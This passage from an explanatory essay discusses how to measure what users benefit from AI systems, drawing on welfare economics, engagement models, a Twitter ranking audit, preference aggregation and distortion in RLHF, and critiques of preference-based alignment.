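She also couldn't chain comparisons. A household might never take white bread when rye is available and never take brioche when white is available, yet sometimes take brioche over rye when the brioche is at the front of the shelf. The criterion then doesn't rank rye against brioche. Its rankings can't form a loop, though, so any short list of options contains at least one that no other option beats.

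This standard is as informative as possible without overruling any choice, and it comes close to ordinary economic analysis when people's inconsistencies are small. It is also strict. If a household picks rye 999 times and white once by an accidental tap, it is false that the household never picks white, so an inspector working from real purchases would have to decide which choices to ignore.

Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to exclude some choices, such as those made in situations that confuse or manipulate people. In the harder case of the doughnuts, one analyst might exclude Friday's choice because the household was giving in to temptation. Another might exclude Sunday's because people appreciate a doughnut properly only when they are about to eat one. Bernheim and Rangel argue that choices alone can't resolve this dispute, and they would keep both and leave the options unranked.

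The criterion also detects only mistakes that a change of framing can undo. If a household misjudges a product in the same way however the shop presents it, the mistaken choice counts as a benefit.

### When more engagement means less benefit

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare an online platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and wonders whether to refill it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. In their model, each user has an impulsive side that reacts to the next item and a reflective side that plans ahead, and only the reflective side's preferences count as the user's real ones.

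The user views a series of posts or videos. Each is worth v on average while the reflective side is still interested, and viewing it uses up time worth W elsewhere. After each item, the reflective side wants to continue with probability q. The impulsive side takes the next item regardless with probability m, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. A visit then has two phases. In the first, the user gets something out of the content. In the second, she has had enough but keeps going until an item fails to hook her. Adding the two phases gives

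average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − mW/(1 − m)

average number of items = 1/(1 − q) + m/(1 − m)

If the average benefit would be negative, the reflective side doesn't open the app. The following results are for v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.75.

| Moreishness, m | Average items viewed | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

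As a platform raises moreishness, m, engagement climbs until the user suddenly quits. Engagement peaks at the point where the user's benefit has fallen to zero, and Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this holds in general when only moreishness changes.

The platform can't recognise the problem from visit length. Raising q from 0.75 to 0.8, with m at 0, also increases the average visit from four items to five, but the benefit rises from 4 to 5 instead of falling to 3. Some moreishness can also be good for users. If more moreish content is also more valuable, so that v = 2 + m, the benefit rises to 5 at m = 0.5 before it falls. A platform that maximises engagement would raise m further, to about 0.88, where visits average 11.5 items and the benefit is again zero.

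The platform in the model has no profit motive. It is designed to help its users, but goes wrong because it treats what they do as what they want. A grocery assistant built to serve a household could make the same mistake if it learned from impulse purchases.

In the model, the reflective side decides whether to visit, so a user who keeps coming back must be at least as well off on average as she would be elsewhere. This holds only if she foresees her own lapses. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people induced to give up social media did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier, which suggests that not everyone foresees them.

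### Estimating value on Twitter

Platforms record more than the length of a visit, and some of the signals they record are closer to a considered judgement than others. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) tried to use this difference to measure value on Twitter (now X). They treated whether a user gets value from a notification as a hidden yes-or-no variable, and estimated the probability of a yes from clicks, replies, retweets and other behaviour.

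Their method needs one signal with a known link to value, called an anchor. They chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value. A simplified version, with invented figures, shows how the anchor gives the other signals a meaning:

1. Assume that users value half of all notifications.
2. Suppose they press the button on 1% of notifications. All of these presses fall on the half they don't value, so users press it on 2% of that half.
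3. Suppose they press it on only 0.1% of the notifications they retweet. If 2% would mean that they valued none of these, 0.1% means that they didn't value 5% of them.
4. A retweet therefore indicates value with a probability of 95%.

Milli and colleagues fitted a fuller version to three days of push notification data from millions of users. Initially, the results were strange: most behaviour lowered the estimated chance that a user valued a notification. People tend to open a notification before deciding they want fewer like it, so opening one looked like a sign of dislike. Allowing for this link changed the estimates.

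| Behaviour | Probability of value, link ignored | Probability of value, link included |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks the notification | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watches the video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Replies | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Marks as favourite | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Retweets | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Lingers over 20 seconds | 0.30 | 0.99 |

The second set of estimates gives a more plausible ordering, but this is weak evidence that the model measures value, because the researchers revised the model when its first results looked wrong. They warn that users sometimes reply out of anger, yet the model treats a reply as strong evidence of value. It also treats lingering on a post for 20 seconds as stronger evidence than marking it as a favourite. To estimate how opening a notification relates to value, they assumed that users valued none of the notifications Twitter had sent at random and half of those its algorithm had chosen.

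Milli and colleagues make clear that they had only begun to validate their measure. They take five kinds of evidence from the handbook that psychologists and educators use for tests. Evidence on content shows whether the available buttons can express what users value. Evidence on thought processes shows why people press them (some Twitter users favourite a post only to bookmark it or end a conversation). Evidence on internal structure shows whether the signals relate to one another as theory predicts, and it is the only kind the researchers tested. The other two kinds show whether the measure predicts outside evidence, such as survey answers, and whether using it has good consequences, such as fewer complaints. An inspector would need these two most, because neither depends on the model's own assumptions.

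### Asking users what they wanted to see

Milli later led a survey study of Twitter's actual ranking algorithm, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), which recruited 806 users in the United States between 11 and 27 February 2023. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all of the posts in random order, without seeing which list each came from.

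The table shows how the algorithm's posts differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship (political posts) | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies (political posts) | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
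| Reader wants to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such posts, political posts only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. But users said they wanted the algorithm's posts only slightly more than recent posts. If ratings followed a bell curve, a random post from the algorithm would beat a random recent post about 52% of the time, or about 45% of the time for political posts. An inspector who estimated benefit from engagement could have certified the algorithm, even though users preferred the political posts they would have seen without it.

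The researchers then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty posts by that person's answers and kept the top ten. This reduced anger and partisanship, but partisanship fell almost entirely because people saw fewer posts by the other side, and hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Breaking ties between equally wanted posts in favour of the less hostile ones reduced hostility without making the lists more one-sided. A designer who prefers that version has to hold that hostility is bad even where readers don't object to it.

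The audit is limited evidence of benefit. It measured reactions to single posts rather than effects on people's lives, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The recent posts weren't a neutral baseline, because the algorithm had influenced whom people followed. Still, the researchers had fixed their main comparisons in advance, and a comparison that used GPT-4 to judge the posts gave similar results.

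### Adding up many people

An AI system such as a chatbot or news feed serves many people, so certifying it requires a rule for combining their preferences. Developers usually pool everyone's comparisons and fit a single reward model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that such a model ranks options by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons each would win against the other options. This ranking can place an option above another that has a greater total benefit.

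They give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well-off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that information about the grant makes 80 students worse off by 1 point each and the other 20 better off by 20 points each. Including it produces a net gain of 320 points, which is 400 gained minus 80 lost. But if every student votes for what is better for them, they vote 80 to 20 against including it, and the reward model learns to give higher scores to answers that leave it out.

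Mistakes would help here, as they did for a single person, because people make more of them when they care less. Whether they help enough for the chatbot to serve its users depends on how carelessly the users answer. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the information still loses, with about 42% of the votes. With β = 0.1, the well-off students choose almost at random and the information wins with about 56%.

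Siththaranjan and colleagues add that raters can have a reason to misreport their preferences to influence the result. As a partial remedy, they estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of just one. The range can show a developer that people disagree, but not whose score should count. In data that mixed ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness, the method detected the conflict between them.

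Collecting more comparisons doesn't solve the problem. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define a method's distortion as the best possible average benefit divided by the average benefit the method achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited data. They assume that each person follows the Boltzmann model with the same β. If each person answers one question, no method can guarantee a distortion below

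(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

where benefits run from 0 to 1. On that scale, the sample grocery certificate's β of 0.1 becomes 10, and the bound is about 5. The most that anyone could guarantee is a fifth of the best possible average.

A small example based on their proof shows why. Suppose an assistant has to choose one of many options for everybody. Option X is worth 100 points to 31.6% of people, who get nothing from the other options. The remaining 68.4% get nothing from X and 10 points from any other option.

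1. When people compare X with another option, nearly all of the first group pick X. With β = 0.1, about 27% of the second group also pick it by mistake.
2. X therefore wins 0.316 + 0.684 × 0.27 = 50% of its comparisons.
3. Comparisons between any two of the other options also split evenly, because nobody cares which of them wins.
4. All the options look identical in the data, so a method can only guess. X has an average benefit of 31.6 points, and each of the others has 6.8.

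With many options, the guess will almost always miss X, and the resulting regret is about 25 points, five times the sample certificate's threshold. The inspector could not detect this by collecting more data of this kind.

Some methods produce more distortion than necessary. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in more than half of the pooled comparisons. For reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for training chatbots, they prove a distortion limit of 25 at β = 10, which applies only if the chatbot can move freely away from its reference policy.

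If the chatbot has to stay close to the model it started from, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. Suppose raters mostly compare answers with one popular answer that the chatbot hardly ever gives. The reward model then scores the chatbot's usual answers by how often each beats the popular one. An answer that a tiny minority loves can win slightly more of these comparisons than one that most people mildly like, and RLHF will then train the chatbot to give it.

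Asking each person several questions might help, because in the example people who pick X once will tend to pick it again. Response times might help too. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard psychological model in which evidence builds up until it reaches a boundary, so people decide faster when they care more. In the example, this model predicts that the group that values X will decide about 4.6 times as fast, on average, when X is one of the options. Echenique and colleagues prove that weighting each choice by its speed recovers the average preference, even when each anonymous person makes only one choice.

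In tests on simulated data and on choices between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones, the method corrected an error that more data could not remove from estimates based on choices alone. The main theorem assumes that everyone has the same boundary. If some people habitually answer fast, the method would count them as caring more, and a developer who rewards raters for speed could bias the estimate. Current alignment datasets don't usually record response times.

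### Should anyone maximise the average?

Even an inspector who knew everyone's exact benefits would need a reason to certify the average. Choosing X gives the highest average but leaves 68% of people with nothing, while any other option leaves 32% with nothing. The average can also be high when the system serves one group badly, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) addresses guarantees for groups of users.

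Arrow's theorem shows that no voting rule based only on rankings can meet a few basic conditions of fairness and efficiency. Echenique and colleagues explain that knowing how strongly people feel avoids this result. It doesn't avoid the problem Peter Eckersley raised in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019). Eckersley drew on proofs from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist. These proofs show that no complete ranking of outcomes can satisfy a few widely shared intuitions all at once.

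Adding up benefits ranks a million people whose lives score 1 above ten thousand whose lives score 80, because the first total is 1,000,000 and the second is 800,000. Averaging avoids this, but implies that a world where everyone scores 80 gets worse when someone joins it with a life that scores 79. Eckersley concluded that a powerful system shouldn't maximise any single function of this kind, and should treat the right ranking as uncertain.

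The theorems matter little for an assistant that orders groceries, because it doesn't affect who exists, but Eckersley's remedy is useful more widely. An inspector could calculate regret under several rules for combining people's benefits, such as the average benefit and the benefit to the worst-off tenth, and certify a system only if it passes under all of them. This is the worst-case method applied to these rules instead of reward functions, so fewer systems pass as more rules are added.

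### Objections to preferences as the standard

Some critics object to deriving the standard from behaviour at all. *The Specification Trap* (2025) appeals to David Hume's point that facts about what is the case do not by themselves imply what ought to be. A complete record of a household's purchases shows only what the household bought. To conclude that an assistant should order the same things, the inspector needs a further premise that no purchase could confirm, such as "people benefit from what they would choose when well informed".

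This is correct, and it shows that a certificate needs a moral premise, but a certificate can have one. Engineers who certify a lift also assume that falling is bad. Nobody disputes their premise, but people do dispute whether a household should get its doughnuts.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences leave out most of what matters about human values. One reason they give is that some values can't be measured on a common scale. Someone choosing between a job abroad and staying to care for her father may think neither option is better. If the two were exactly equal, an extra €100 in salary would decide the choice, but for most people it wouldn't. A reward function has to score one option higher or both the same, so no reward function describes how she values them, and "regret below 5 points" has no meaning for her decision.

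They also argue that people have reasons for their preferences. Suppose a household buys oat milk because its lodger can't digest ordinary milk. An assistant that has learned the preference but not the reason will keep ordering oat milk after the lodger leaves. More data on past purchases would only make it more confident that the household wants oat milk.

*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) argues that aligning a system with observed behaviour can build statistical biases into it. The admissions chatbot learned from customers who were mostly well-off. The paper recommends caution with such data and proposes prescriptive alignment, which starts from stated principles, as one alternative.

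Using harm instead of benefit as the standard doesn't entirely avoid these difficulties. Young (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Complete Harm Specification in AI Alignment*, argues that if harm lies outside a system's specification, the specification never contains all the information about it. In information-theoretic terms, the uncertainty about whether something is harmful always exceeds the information the specification provides about it.

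That conclusion follows largely from the assumption that harm lies outside the specification. An incomplete specification can still be useful. Suppose half of all cases are harmful, so there is one bit of uncertainty about each case, and the specification removes 0.9 bits of it. If false positives and false negatives are equally common, the specification misclassifies about 1.3% of cases, which could be good enough for a certificate that allows a harm rate of 5%.

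### What could replace choice?

One reply to the critics is to measure benefit by the preferences people endorse on reflection. An inspector could show the household a month of its orders, with what it spent, ate and threw away, and ask which orders it was glad of. The sampling bounds apply to these answers as to any other judgements. But people's considered answers can also reflect prejudice, as the re-ranked Twitter posts suggest, and a month with the assistant may have changed what they endorse. Someone also has to decide how much reflection is enough.

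Another reply is to measure outcomes. A company could give the assistant to a random half of the households that apply and later compare the two halves on diet, spending, waste and life satisfaction. This needs no model of choice, and it compares life with and without the assistant. However, Bernheim argues that treating well-being as directly measurable raises serious conceptual difficulties. One practical difficulty is weighing the outcomes against each other. If the assistant saves a household €10 a week but makes its meals slightly duller, somebody has to decide whether that is an improvement, and the obvious people to ask are the members of the household.

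Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a third approach, in which a system must meet standards for its role that the people it affects have agreed on. We expect a pharmacist to dispense the right drug, warn about side effects and keep records private, rather than to maximise her customers' satisfaction. People who disagree about what makes a good life can still agree on those duties. The duties of a grocery assistant might include respecting allergies, pointing out price rises, disclosing which products a supplier paid to promote, and asking before it places a new kind of order.

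An inspector can check most of these duties without a reward function. The agreement is harder to reach, because a supermarket will usually have more say in drafting the standard than its customers do, and people who don't shop there may have none. Meeting the standard, like having a low harm rate, doesn't guarantee a benefit.
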